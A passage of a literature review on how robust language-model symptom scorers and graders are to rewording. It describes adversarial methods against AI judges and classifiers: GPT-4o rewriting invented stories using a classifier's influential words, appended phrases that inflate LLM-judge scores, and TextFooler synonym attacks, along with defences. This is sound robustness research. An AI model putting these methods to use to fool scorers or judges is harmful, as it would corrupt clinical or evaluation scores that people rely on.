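| cooperative | 82.4 | 77.6 | 74.1 | 90.6 | 69.4 | 78.8 |
| vague | 81.2 | 84.7 | 69.4 | 89.4 | 72.9 | 79.5 |
| incoherent | 81.2 | 82.4 | 72.9 | 92.9 | 76.5 | 81.2 |
| withholding facts | 74.1 | 68.2 | 62.4 | 76.5 | 63.5 | 68.9 |
| inventing symptoms | 63.5 | 55.3 | 54.1 | 60.0 | 49.4 | 56.5 |
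| incoherent and withholding | 70.6 | 70.6 | 62.4 | 81.2 | 61.2 | 69.2 |
| incoherent and inventing | 51.8 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 52.9 | 30.6 | 40.9 |

Vague or incoherent patients change how they express themselves, while withholding or inventing information changes the content of what they say. Vagueness and incoherence alone did not measurably reduce accuracy. GPT-5.4's drop from 82.4% to 81.2% is a difference of one case out of 85. Invented symptoms lowered every model's accuracy by 19 to 31 percentage points.

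The large drop is not evidence of sensitivity to wording, because even a doctor who reasons soundly may reach the wrong diagnosis when told about symptoms the patient doesn't have.

However, the effects of form and content can interact. Incoherence made no difference when the patient was also withholding facts, but it lowered diagnostic performance by another 16 percentage points when the patient was inventing symptoms. Jumbled answers may make contradictions harder to notice, although Luo and colleagues didn't test this.

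The reassuring result for vague speech also has limits. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their vague and incoherent patients were less clear but didn't give less information. The incoherent ones even revealed slightly more of the relevant facts because they talked more. Many real people who answer vaguely also leave things out. The doctor models could follow up on unclear answers, whereas a scorer that reads a finished interview can't.

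The models also only had to identify the illness, not rate its severity. "A bit dizzy" and "terribly dizzy" may point to the same inner-ear problem, but they would get different scores on a severity scale. Small effects could have gone unnoticed, since each model diagnosed each case only once under each condition. Claude's accuracy rose by 7 points with vague patients while DeepSeek's fell by 5, and much of both changes is probably chance.

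### Rewriting invented stories to look true

In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) tested how much an attacker needs to know about the system. They used 243 true stories that people had written about events in their own lives, and 262 that other people had invented from short summaries of such events.

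People who rated the original stories for truthfulness couldn't tell the true ones from the deceptive ones. A second group rated only how detailed each story was, because earlier research had found that true accounts tend to contain more detail. They rated the true stories slightly more detailed, by 0.30 standard deviations. Two classifiers did better than chance. One that counts words and short phrases got 64% right, and a fine-tuned language model got 78%.

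In the first experiment, GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the invented stories to seem truthful to human readers. The gap in detail ratings shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The simple classifier's accuracy stayed at 64% to 65%. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to 71% after a plain request to make the story seem true, but only to 77% when GPT-4 Turbo also had to add details nobody could check.

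In the second experiment, GPT-4o received information about its target. One prompt explained that human readers would judge the story by its amount of detail. The other described the simple classifier, listed the ten word stems and phrases that most influenced its predictions, and gave the probability it had assigned to the story being true.

| Invented stories | Gap in people's detail ratings | Simple classifier's accuracy |
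|---|---|---|
| original | 0.30 | 64% |
| rewritten to fool people | −0.04 | 63% |
| rewritten to fool the classifier | 0.36 | 51% |

The rewrites worked only against the target they were written for. They reduced the share of invented stories that the classifier recognised from 80% to 55%, which is about the same as the share of true stories it wrongly labelled as invented. This suggests that good information about a target can replace much of the search, because GPT-4o achieved the reduction with one rewrite per story and no chance to check the result, whereas TextFooler can need hundreds of queries.

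An attacker who wants to change a symptom score already has some of this information. The public questionnaires and SINAI's published prompt show which symptoms count, but not which phrases the model fails to detect. The classifier's list of influential words was much more specific.

This attack would be hard to transfer to symptom scoring because that list consists largely of time expressions, such as "week ago", "month ago", "recent" and "last". An invented story is still invented after "last month" is added, but adding the phrase to a description of insomnia could change the correct score.

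Kleinberg and colleagues measured how similar the second experiment's rewrites were to the originals. Similarity averaged 0.91 for rewrites aimed at people and 0.95 for those aimed at the classifier. Readers also rated how realistically each text followed from its event summary, and the originals and both sets of rewrites averaged 3.8 to 3.9 out of 5. These checks suit a study of lying, but a rewrite that adds detail to impress readers probably wouldn't pass a two-way entailment test.

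### Language models as graders

Models that grade essays or other models' answers resemble symptom scorers more closely, because they read a text and return a number on a short scale. In an early study, *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) searched for a short phrase that would raise the score of any text when added at the end. Their program built the phrase one word at a time, choosing whichever word raised the average score most.

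Adding a four-word phrase raised the average scores given by FlanT5-xl, a small Google model. On a scale from 1 to 5, its score for the overall quality of news summaries rose from 3.7 to 4.7, and for replies in a conversation from 2.9 to 4.6. The phrases also worked on Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5, though less consistently. They had much less effect when FlanT5-xl compared two texts instead of scoring one, raising a text's average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) later tried 15 attacks on a wider range of models and found no model family that was robust to all of them.

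Most of these attacks add something to a text, such as a fake instruction or a string of odd words, instead of rewording it. They show that a grader's score can depend on words unrelated to what it is supposed to measure, but a person describing low mood wouldn't write such phrases by accident.

Newer graders have done better in some tests. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, studied a scorer built on GPT-5 models that rates, from 1 to 5, how students say they would handle difficult situations. They had GPT-5 mini rewrite 545 answers at six reading levels while keeping the meaning. The original answers averaged 3.11, compared with 2.89 for the simplest versions, at about a third-grade level, and 3.22 for the most complex. Adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the average to 3.28.

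Walsh and Ivan, who work for the company that runs the test, conclude that vocabulary and sentence structure hardly matter. A drop of a fifth of a point is small for one answer, but the averages rise almost steadily with reading level, so people who write simply would tend to score slightly lower on each answer. A drop of the same fraction of the PHQ-9's range would be about 1.5 points, enough to matter for someone near the cut-off. Part of the drop may reflect lost content, since the simplest versions averaged 42 words and the originals 54. Apart from one example, Walsh and Ivan don't report how far the scores of individual answers shifted.

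Models seem to find it harder to grade on scales with several levels than to answer yes-or-no questions. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND paraphrased texts and checked whether four models still gave the expected score. The models were fairly consistent when deciding only whether an answer was harmful. On school essays scored from 1 to 6, the worst model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the expected score to only four of ten paraphrases, so its 40% rate is very imprecise. A score that was off by a single point counted as a failure. In most of the benchmarks, changes to spacing and line breaks caused more failures than paraphrases did.

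In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a synonym attack on a scorer. They had Qwen2.5 72B mark short answers to science questions, then altered the answers in seven ways. Synonym substitution reduced agreement with human marks the most, while paraphrasing made almost no difference.

The examples weaken this apparently strong evidence that synonyms are dangerous. In one, "The motor will go on" became "The alarm will go off", and the model correctly marked the new answer wrong. In another, the substitutions left a sentence about minerals almost unreadable. Deng and colleagues recognise that such changes may explain the result. They didn't check which altered answers kept their original meaning, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the model's errors.

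### What carries over to symptom scoring

The medical questions have an answer key, so a model that switches from the right diagnosis to a wrong one has made an error. Without an answer key for symptom severity, both scores may be defensible when a sleep score drops from 2 to 1. The clinician in Alkaeed and colleagues' study only had to confirm that two texts described the same case, which is easier than judging how severe a symptom sounds.

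Exam marking is one example of how much careful readers can differ. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), two human graders marked the same 570 computer-science exams and differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The best model's average error was 1.64 points. The human difference is about 7% of the scale, equivalent to about two points on the PHQ-9, though clinicians may agree more or less closely than exam graders.

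The rates of answer change can't be converted into score points either. When two answers are about equally likely, rewording can switch a diagnosis model to a different illness, but it usually moves a symptom scorer by only one point. One-point changes could be more common, because neighbouring scores are often both plausible, but each does less damage. Multiple-choice tests also can't show whether the changes go in the same direction, because their answers have no order.

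Symptom scorers, unlike the models in the medical experiment, often have a noise floor above zero. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of how graders respond to reworded instructions, explains why subtracting that floor from the observed change can mislead. If a grader's repeated scores for identical text already disagree often, rewording can add little further disagreement, so the subtraction can make an erratic grader look stable. This could easily happen with Llama 3.1 8B, whose repeated HADS scores agreed poorly on some transcripts.

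The medical experiment's results apply best to symptom scorers built on small open models, because several of the models it tested are the same size as those in symptom scorers, and one is used in such a scorer.

Instructions can also increase scoring errors. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, a short preamble telling the model to be a strict grader raised the average error to at least 8 points out of 35 for 14 of 17 open models. Two sentences about withholding credit caused the increase, and one of them, "never give partial credit", was enough to make two of three models stop grading properly. SINAI's zero rule is milder, but it also tells the model to withhold points when in doubt. To test whether the rule makes scores more sensitive to wording, researchers would need to score the same reworded messages with and without it.

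## Evidence from clinical interviews and patients' own language

The strength of the studies below is that they use the unaltered words of real people, many of them patients, and have scores from clinicians or questionnaires for comparison. They can show whether models do worse when people talk about their lives without naming their symptoms. They can't measure how much rewording alone changes a score, because each interview exists in only one wording. Even two interviews with the same person differ in content as well as phrasing.

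### Two interviews with the same person

Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, compared two interviews with each of 110 people on a university campus. Their average age was 20, and most had few symptoms of depression.

The life-history interview came first and resembled a patient's first appointment. It had 31 broad questions about study and work, relationships, sleep, eating and exercise, health, and ways of coping. The diagnostic interview came next, with ten yes-or-no questions that closely follow the official criteria for depression, such as whether the person had felt tired. Each "yes" added a point to a total from 0 to 10.

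The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B to judge from each transcript whether each of the ten symptoms had been present in the past two weeks. For both interviews, they compared the models' answers with the interviewer's scores from the diagnostic interview. Li and colleagues call using a model to score the diagnostic interview a "mirror" evaluation, because the same questions produced both the text and the score.

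| Measure (range across the three models) | Diagnostic interview | Life-history interview |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the interviewer's total | 0.88–0.90 | 0.56–0.63 |
| Average error, in symptoms | 0.3–0.6 | 1.2 |
| Share of reported symptoms that the model found | 86–92% | 40–44% |
| Share of the model's symptoms that the person had reported | 66–90% | 33–37% |
| Correlation with the person's own PHQ-9 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.49–0.55 |

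Li and colleagues attribute the near-perfect results for the diagnostic interview to criterion contamination, which occurs when the score a model has to predict comes from the same information the model reads. For example, someone who has felt worthless might say "no" out of embarrassment when the interviewer asks about it. The interviewer records a 0, and the model reads the same "no" and also answers 0, so the two agree but are both wrong. This agreement shows that a model can act as a reliable second rater of the same answers, but not that it can recognise depression. Li and colleagues put the LLAMADRS study in this category because its models scored a scale by reading patients' answers to that scale.

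The PHQ-9 offered a more independent check, since participants filled it in separately. The diagnostic interview lost its advantage when model scores were compared with the PHQ-9 instead. That alone doesn't prove contamination, because the interviewers' own totals correlated with the PHQ-9 at only 0.58, and a model that reproduced those totals exactly would also have reached only 0.58. The life-history interviews are more telling, because they did about as well even though the interviewers rarely asked directly about most of the symptoms.

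Good results on diagnostic interviews are weak evidence that a model is robust to rewording. The interviewer's question names the symptom and the person often answers in a word or two, so there is little wording to vary.

The life-history results are harder to interpret. The models found fewer than half of the reported symptoms, but some symptoms never came up in the life-history transcripts. One participant described healthy eating and no fussiness about food, then reported a change in appetite in the diagnostic interview. The model's "no" counted as an error, although nothing in the life-history transcript indicated the symptom. Li and colleagues don't know how many misses were like this, so the low detection rate may not mean that the models need explicit symptom words.

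The models also listed symptoms that people hadn't reported. For every 100 reported symptoms, GPT-4 Turbo identified about 40 and added roughly 68 others. Some of these came from talk of past distress, which the models treated as current. Depending on explicit words could explain why the models missed symptoms, but not why they added these.

When Li and colleagues changed the models' low-confidence "yes" answers to "no", GPT-4 Turbo's correlation for the life-history interviews rose from 0.57 to 0.64. Demanding stronger evidence made the totals more accurate but might make them depend more on whether people state a symptom plainly.

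### Open interviews and missing statements

In another comparison, open interviews lowered the scores considerably. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (Chen, Horga and Escola, 2025) studied 409 people at high risk of schizophrenia. OpenAI's o3-mini used their interviews to estimate their total scores on the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale, which rates 24 symptoms from 1 to 7.

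The model's total scores were on average 1.3 points too low for 374 English interviews that asked about psychotic symptoms, and 10.4 points too low for 238 open interviews in English. Patients averaged about 38, which is 14 points above the lowest possible total of 24. The model's estimates from open interviews averaged 28, only 4 points above that minimum.

The model most clearly underestimated the items for anxiety, depression, guilt, suspiciousness and hallucinations. Chen and colleagues suggest that these ratings depend on explicit statements from the patient, which open interviews often lack. Criterion contamination is a less likely explanation here, because the rating scale had a separate assessment. However, the result doesn't show whether these symptoms went unmentioned or patients described them indirectly.

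The model also underestimated totals from open interviews by 4.8 points in Spanish and 6.9 in Korean, less than in English. The earlier comparison of translated posts, however, found more underestimates in Chinese than in English. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues compared different patients and kept the instructions in English.

### Korean interviews with cancer patients

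*Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two explanations, because a psychiatrist reviewed the models' errors one by one. The South Korean team recorded interviews with 101 people receiving cancer care, 88 of them women. Three psychiatrists conducted the interviews, during which they scored 39 items from 0 to 3. The items covered psychiatric symptoms, physical symptoms and how much these interfered with daily life.

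GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the transcripts. Their agreement with the psychiatrists was 0.87, 0.84 and 0.82 respectively, where 1 is perfect. Another psychiatrist, who re-rated 30 of the cases, reached 0.91.

These figures come from favourable conditions. The psychiatrists had scored the same conversations that the models read, so this was also a mirror evaluation, although Kim and colleagues don't use the term. For each symptom, the models also received the excerpt that the psychiatrist had marked during the interview. A model that has to find the relevant sentence itself has more chances to miss an unusual phrase.

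Kim and colleagues treated a score of 2 or 3 as clinically significant and examined every case in which a model and a psychiatrist disagreed about clinical significance. Although the models were instructed to give the lower score when the evidence was unclear, they scored too high more often than too low, in 57% of GPT-4o's disagreements, 70% of Claude's and 63% of Gemini's.

The reviewing psychiatrist sorted the disagreements by cause:

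| Finding on review | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript too unclear to decide | 97 | 88 | 118 |
| Too high: misapplied severity criteria | 35 | 76 | 81 |
| Too high: read too much into an indirect cue | 9 | 25 | 17 |
| Too high: other reasons | 29 | 44 | 43 |
| Too low: misapplied severity criteria | 41 | 13 | 13 |
| Too low: missed an indirect cue | 23 | 44 | 71 |
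| Too low: other reasons | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| All disagreements | 248 | 301 | 355 |

Misapplying criteria, such as by misjudging how often a symptom occurred, was the most common cause of definite errors overall, but missing indirect cues was the most common reason Claude and Gemini gave scores that were definitely too low. Of the psychiatrists' 743 clinically significant ratings, Gemini missed 71 (about 10%) because the patient had expressed the symptom indirectly. Claude missed 6% for this reason, and GPT-4o missed 3%.

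This is the best evidence in these interviews that indirect wording can make a scorer miss a symptom. It fits the earlier experiment in which some models replied harmfully to hints of suicidal thoughts. But it is not a rewording test, because nobody checked whether the models would have scored the same symptoms correctly if the patients had stated them plainly. The reviewer could also see both scores and the model's explanation. A second reviewer checked 150 cases and largely agreed on which ones were too unclear to decide, but Kim and colleagues report no such check on the causes. The psychiatrists had also seen and heard the patients, so some of their scores may rest on tone of voice, which transcripts don't record.

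In 29% to 39% of the disagreements, even a trained reader couldn't determine the right score from the text.

### ADAPTS: good ranking, wrong level

In *ADAPTS*, Vail, Cicconet and colleagues (2026) describe a system developed by their employer, Deliberate Solutions. It scores symptoms from the Hamilton scales for depression and anxiety, which clinicians fill in after an interview. The system assigns each symptom to its own agent, a separate run of a language model with its own instructions. It has 15 agents for depression and 13 for anxiety. Vail and colleagues left out items that require watching the patient, such as slowed movement.

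Each agent searches the whole interview for passages about its symptom, so the order of the questions doesn't matter. It then writes a justification that cites the patient's words before giving a score. For depression, it assesses frequency and intensity separately, then combines them. This should stop it from overrating a mild symptom just because the patient talked about it at length.

Vail and colleagues tested five models on 204 interviews, 121 with patients of eating-disorder services and 83 from a study of depression. In a second version of the depression test, they added rules from expert clinicians, such as ignoring insomnia with an obvious outside cause. Each cell below gives the correlation with the clinicians' totals, followed by the average error in points.

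| Model | Depression | Depression, added rules | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.80; 3.4 | 0.88; 3.7 | 0.92; 2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.84; 3.3 | 0.86; 3.8 | 0.93; 2.2 |
| GPT OSS | 0.81; 3.2 | 0.85; 2.7 | 0.91; 3.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.84; 4.4 | 0.85; 3.4 | 0.62; 16.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.85; 3.6 | 0.86; 3.9 | 0.92; 2.5 |

Apart from Llama on anxiety, the models ranked patients well but often got the absolute level wrong. Vail and colleagues conclude that the added rules improved absolute agreement, but the average error rose for three of the five models. Their abstract gives 0.877 as the best absolute agreement, but in their results that figure is DeepSeek's correlation, and the best absolute agreement on depression with the added rules is 0.844.

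In a small check, a senior clinician re-rated the interviews with the largest discrepancies. The system's totals differed from this expert's by 22 points altogether, and the original clinicians' totals differed from the expert's by 26. The margin is narrow, and these unusual cases can't show how the system and the original clinicians compare on ordinary interviews.

Some item scores were also weak even when the totals were good. For the depression scale's item on psychological anxiety, no model's scores correlated with the clinicians' above 0.37. Xian, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Multilingual Depression Detection and Severity Assessment*, similarly report that DeepSeek-V3 detected depression well in clinical interviews, but its severity ratings agreed poorly with a human evaluator's, especially for mild depression.

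### Why a stable bias is not sensitivity to wording

Vail and colleagues describe their models as stable but badly calibrated, meaning that a model applies a consistent standard that differs from the clinicians'. To see how this differs from sensitivity to wording, suppose a score has four parts:

S(x) = t + b + w(x) + e

Here t is the person's true severity, b is a bias that is the same for everybody, w(x) is the effect of the particular wording, and e is random variation. If x′ is a rewording with the same meaning, t and b cancel in the score shift, apart from which only noise remains:

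S(x′) − S(x) = w(x′) − w(x) + noise

A large b is therefore no evidence about the size of w. A clinic can correct for b by moving its cut-off, but this doesn't correct for w because w differs from message to message.

The published ADAPTS figures include one agreement measure that counts a constant offset as disagreement and another that does not. Comparing the two gives a rough estimate of 2.8 points for Claude's constant offset on the depression scale. Removing that offset would reduce the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, only from 4.7 to about 3.7 points.

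The remaining 3.7 points may include effects of wording, random variation and the clinicians' own errors, which the study cannot separate. The study may also miss some effects of wording, because the clinicians heard the same words that the models read, and a phrase that misled both would not appear as an error.

The size of the bias also varied between the two datasets. Gemini's average error on the depression scale was 2.2 points for the eating-disorder patients and 4.9 in the depression study, while Llama's was 5.0 and 3.5. The datasets differed in patients, interview format and how clinicians arrived at the reference scores, so the cause is unclear, but a correction that works for one clinic may not work for another.

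### Groups that express depression differently

When many people in a group share a way of speaking, the effect of wording on a model's scores can act like a bias against that group. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, looked for racial differences in the Facebook posts of 868 Americans. They matched equal numbers of Black and White users by age and gender, and everyone filled in the PHQ-9.

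Many earlier studies found that people with depression use words like "I" and "me" more often. Rai and colleagues found this pattern only among White users. Black users said "I" more often overall, but no more often when they were more depressed. Of 23 negative-emotion topics associated with depression in the whole sample, five were associated with severity only among White users. These five included self-criticism, worthlessness and feeling like an outsider.

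The researchers also trained separate models on each group's posts to predict PHQ-9 totals. The table shows how strongly the predictions correlated with the actual totals.

| Posts used for training | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Training on Black users' posts didn't help, so a lack of Black users in the training data can't be the whole explanation. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in features the researchers didn't measure, such as tone of voice.

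De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objects that Facebook is public, and people who expect prejudice have good reason to hide distress there. They may speak differently in private or in therapy. De Freitas also points out that the models were old. Rai and colleagues used counts of words and topics, and in a second test they used BERT, which was trained on far less text than current models.

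Both objections are reasonable, and a current scorer that reads an interview might do better. The finding is still a reason for caution about scorers that rate style, such as the one by Lee, Han and Woo. If self-focused language is associated with depression in one group but not in another, the same answer would justify different scores in the two groups.

Even within a group, a link between language and depression can depend on the topic. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives* reports a link in young adults only for stories about bad experiences. An interviewer who asks about a happy memory may therefore hear few signs of depression in how the person talks.

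Cultural idioms of distress are closer to paraphrase because they describe a symptom in a community's own standard words. *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (2026) gives the examples "My head dey heavy" and "I no get ginger for body", which can express tiredness, low mood or a loss of pleasure. The paper argues that general-purpose models often misread or overlook such phrases, and its remedy is a model trained to interpret them.

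Models may also treat depression symptoms as much the same across cultures. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West* (2025) tested whether models reproduce known differences in the symptoms that people from different cultures report. Models had difficulty doing this when prompted in English. Prompts in local languages helped somewhat, but the models still ranked symptoms in much the same order for every culture. The test measured which symptoms models associate with each culture, not how they score patients, so it gives only a reason to suspect uneven scoring.

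### What practitioners read as signs of depression

Practitioners sometimes look for signs that no symptom scale lists. In *A Large Language Model–Based System for Depression Symptom Identification*, Alotaibi, Sas and Rahmani (2026) asked six mental health practitioners to mark signs of depression in online posts and compare their notes with those of a version of GPT-3.5. The model sorted phrases into symptoms, risk, time, lifestyle and medical conditions.

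The practitioners agreed with most of the model's output. However, they read social withdrawal, money trouble and major life changes as indirect signs of depression, while the model often classified them as lifestyle. This difference could affect a score because Alotaibi and colleagues defined severity by the number of symptoms, and a phrase classified as lifestyle would not add to that number.

They then expanded the model to ten categories, including withdrawal from social contact and financial instability. Eight other practitioners reviewed this version, and many estimated that its assessments were 80% to 95% similar to their own. These estimates were impressions based on a few posts each and did not measure accuracy.

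More categories wouldn't necessarily make a PHQ-9 score more accurate. Withdrawal may be evidence of lost interest, which is a PHQ-9 item, but debt is not an item. A scorer that raised the total because of debt would depart from the questionnaire, even if the practitioner's concern about debt was sensible.

The practitioners also gave examples of distress that literal reading could miss. One described a teenager in a post as lonely and low in self-worth, although the teenager "never used any of those words". Others mentioned clients who joke about severe experiences or describe them poetically.

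Some of the clinicians' remarks suggest that they respond to a patient's wording as well as the underlying meaning. One treated repeated statements of hopelessness, in slightly different phrases, as a sign of greater severity. Another linked severity to words such as "dark" and "heavy". If clinicians respond to particular words, replacing those words with near-synonyms could change a clinician's score as well as a model's.

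## Defences and what is known of their effect

Nobody seems to have tested a defence by rewording people's messages and measuring how much a symptom scorer's results still change. The existing evidence comes from symptom scorers tested without rewording, or from rewording experiments on other tasks.

| Defence | Closest test so far | Did it reword the text that the model read? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on altered text | suicide-risk levels; general text | only the general text |
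| Certified robustness | general text | yes, with listed synonyms |
| Detecting substituted words | news items and reviews | yes |
| Rewriting into a standard form | news items and reviews, by replacing rare words | yes |
| Averaging over rewordings | symptom scores | no, only the instructions |
| Quoted evidence | symptom scores; detecting depression in videos | no |
| Separate item scores | symptom scores | no |
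| Agents that check each other | medical exam questions | yes, with "linguistic noise" |
| Follow-up questions | diagnosis of simulated patients | partly, through vague patients |
| Withholding uncertain scores | symptom scores | no |
| Adding a questionnaire | symptom scores | no |
| Clinician review near the cut-off | no direct test | – |

### Training on altered text

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model, add the altered texts to the training data with their original labels, and retrain the model. Data augmentation also adds reworded texts, but developers don't choose the rewordings for their effect on the model.

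ASHA (2021), an early example from mental health, rated suicide risk on five levels from a person's social media posts. Its designers added small disturbances to the numbers that represent a post inside the model, not to the words. They tested its accuracy on ordinary posts, so the results don't show how well it would withstand synonym substitutions.

*FireBERT* (Mein, Hartman and Morris, 2020) tested three ways of protecting BERT from TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. The tests used film reviews and sentence pairs where the model had to judge whether one entailed the other. The first method trained BERT on word variants. The second left BERT's training unchanged, made several variants of each incoming text and combined the model's answers. The third worked like the second, but made the variants by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of a word. The table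 gives accuracy in percent. "Ready-made" attacks are texts that had already fooled the unprotected model, and "new" attacks are ones that TextFooler built against each protected version.

| Version of BERT | Reviews, original | Reviews, ready-made | Pairs, original | Pairs, ready-made | Pairs, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unprotected | 90.6 | 0.2 | 84.3 | 2.9 | 12.7 |
| retrained on ordinary text | 90.5 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 50.1 | – |
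| trained on word variants | 90.0 | 87.2 | 82.7 | 80.0 | 31.6 |
| combining answers to word variants | 51.8 | 77.8 | 72.5 | 59.1 | 27.6 |
| combining answers with noise | 88.4 | 62.0 | 75.7 | 63.2 | 46.3 |
| variant training plus noise | – | – | – | – | 54.5 |

Most of the gain on reviews that training on variants showed against ready-made attacks came from simply training BERT again. Ready-made attacks exploit the weaknesses of one copy of a model, and a newly trained copy has different weaknesses. When TextFooler could attack the protected model directly, accuracy on sentence pairs fell to 31.6%. These new attacks used a different set of texts, so the last column isn't strictly comparable with the others, but the gap is large. The attacker had to change about 30% more words and try about 30% more versions.

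Variant training reduced accuracy on ordinary text only slightly. Combining answers to word variants reduced accuracy on ordinary film reviews to 51.8%, close to chance, and Mein and colleagues could not explain why.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports similar results for models that return a number for a text, including reward models, which rate a chatbot's replies. The reward model tested was a version of Llama 3.2 3B, smaller than SINAI's scorer. One attack replaced words with another language model's guesses, for up to 512 rounds, until a bad reply outscored a good one. It succeeded 99.3% of the time against the ordinary model and 97.0% against one that had received four kinds of adversarial training. The training raised the attack's average number of rounds from 49 to 83, and accuracy on ordinary tests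 barely changed (63.3% and 62.9%).

Tamber and colleagues also trained models to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores, which is the obvious training method for a symptom scorer. This gave little protection, and they left it out of their combined training. However, they tested it only against typing errors, word swaps and inserted text, not against paraphrase attacks, where it should help most. Their word swaps also didn't have to keep the meaning, so the success rates are weak evidence about swaps that a clinician would accept.

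Research on detecting machine-written text provides some evidence on defences against paraphrases. In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026), detectors trained on text that had been paraphrased once were robust to one and two rounds of paraphrasing, and training on two rounds added little. But in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition in which teams had the attackers' code, synonym and paraphrase attacks were among the hardest to defend against. The detection rate for each was about 61%, although the two best teams detected 97.7% of machine-written texts overall.

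The benefit may also depend on how much of the text someone alters. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) found little difference between ordinary and specially trained classifiers when synonyms replaced 30% of the eligible words. Training with masked words helped when 50% or more were replaced, which is far more than a person changes by softening two phrases in a message.

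Symptom scoring adds a danger that these tasks mostly lack, because the training can teach a model to ignore words that truly mark severity. Suppose clinicians give 100 training messages with the word "tired" a score of 1 for loss of energy, and 100 messages with "exhausted" a score of 2. A developer treats the words as synonyms, swaps them in every message and keeps the old scores. Half the messages with "tired" now carry a 1 and half a 2. A model that minimises squared error, and has nothing else to go on, will predict the average:

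(100 × 1 + 100 × 2) / 200 = 1.5

The same happens to "exhausted". The model now gives both words the same score, so a synonym attack that swaps them can't change the score. But the model has also lost a distinction it used to make correctly, and a test that measures only score shifts would record the change as an improvement.

One variant in FireBERT, generated with TextFooler's own word embedding, changed "movie" to "photography" and "adults" to "matures". A film review stays positive after such changes, but the correct severity score for a description of symptoms may change. A clinician would need to approve the training pairs for a symptom scorer, and the training data should also include pairs in which one word does change the score. This takes clinicians' time and requires a model that the developer can retrain, whereas many scorers are general models that receive only a prompt.

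### Guarantees against listed synonyms

Certified robustness aims to prove mathematically that no substitution from a fixed list can change a model's answer, or change its score by more than a stated amount. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some methods are hard to scale to large models. Randomised smoothing is easier to apply because it needs only the model's outputs. A program creates many versions of a text by replacing words with random picks from their synonym lists, which include the original word, and runs the model on each version. The final result is the majority answer or, for a scorer, the average score.

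If "drained" and "sapped" have exactly the same list, messages that differ only in these words produce the same random versions equally often. Their smoothed scores are then identical. Usually the lists only overlap. Suppose the two lists are equally long and share a fraction q of their words, and an attacker changes r words. The program's random picks for the two messages can then be paired so that they match with probability q^r. Only the unmatched versions can receive different scores, and an item score can differ by at most 3, so

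|shift in the smoothed item score| ≤ 3(1 − q^r)

With q = 0.9, the limit on the shift in a score from 0 to 3 is 0.3 points for one changed word, 1.2 for five and 2.6 for twenty. The last limit guarantees almost nothing, since it covers most of the scale. A BDI-II total runs from 0 to 63, so the limit for a single word is already 6.3 points, which could take someone from the bottom of the mild band into the moderate one. Actual shifts may be far smaller, but the guarantee doesn't rule out one that large. It also weakens as an attacker gets more words to change, and a conversation contains hundreds.

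This defence also takes a lot of computation. With 100 random versions, a system like SINAI's, which rescores the whole log after every answer, would have to score the log 100 times per turn.

*CluCERT* (2025) proposes a way to make smoothing faster and its guarantees stronger. The method samples synonyms quickly and removes less informative words, then calculates the guarantee on the remaining text. This suits texts with a lot of filler. In a description of symptoms, the method would have to keep words such as "no", "a bit" and "most days", which it could easily remove as filler.

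An informed attacker can avoid the guarantee by paraphrasing or by using a word that isn't on the list. The list is just as much of a problem. If it treats "tired" as a synonym of "exhausted", the model has to give the two similar scores to meet the guarantee, even if the scores should differ.

### Detecting or undoing a substitution

Another approach is to inspect the message before it is scored, without changing the scorer. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step detector that uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to detect words that another model has swapped into a text.

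1. ELECTRA estimates, for each word, how likely it is to be a replacement.
2. The program masks the five most suspicious words.
3. The classifier reads the text with and without the masks. If the probability of its original answer changes by more than about 0.3, the program flags the text as an attack.

Hiding words in a text should undo an attack that depends on a few carefully chosen ones, but should have little effect on an ordinary text. Zhu and colleagues tested a detector based on this idea on BERT classifiers of news items, film reviews and restaurant reviews. With the threshold set so that 10% of ordinary texts raised a false alarm, the detector caught 96% to 100% of the texts altered by four word-substitution attacks. One of the four was the stricter version of TextFooler by Morris and colleagues, so the detector doesn't only catch clumsy replacements. It is also fast, taking 35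 seconds to check and classify 2,444 news items, compared with 9 seconds for classification alone.

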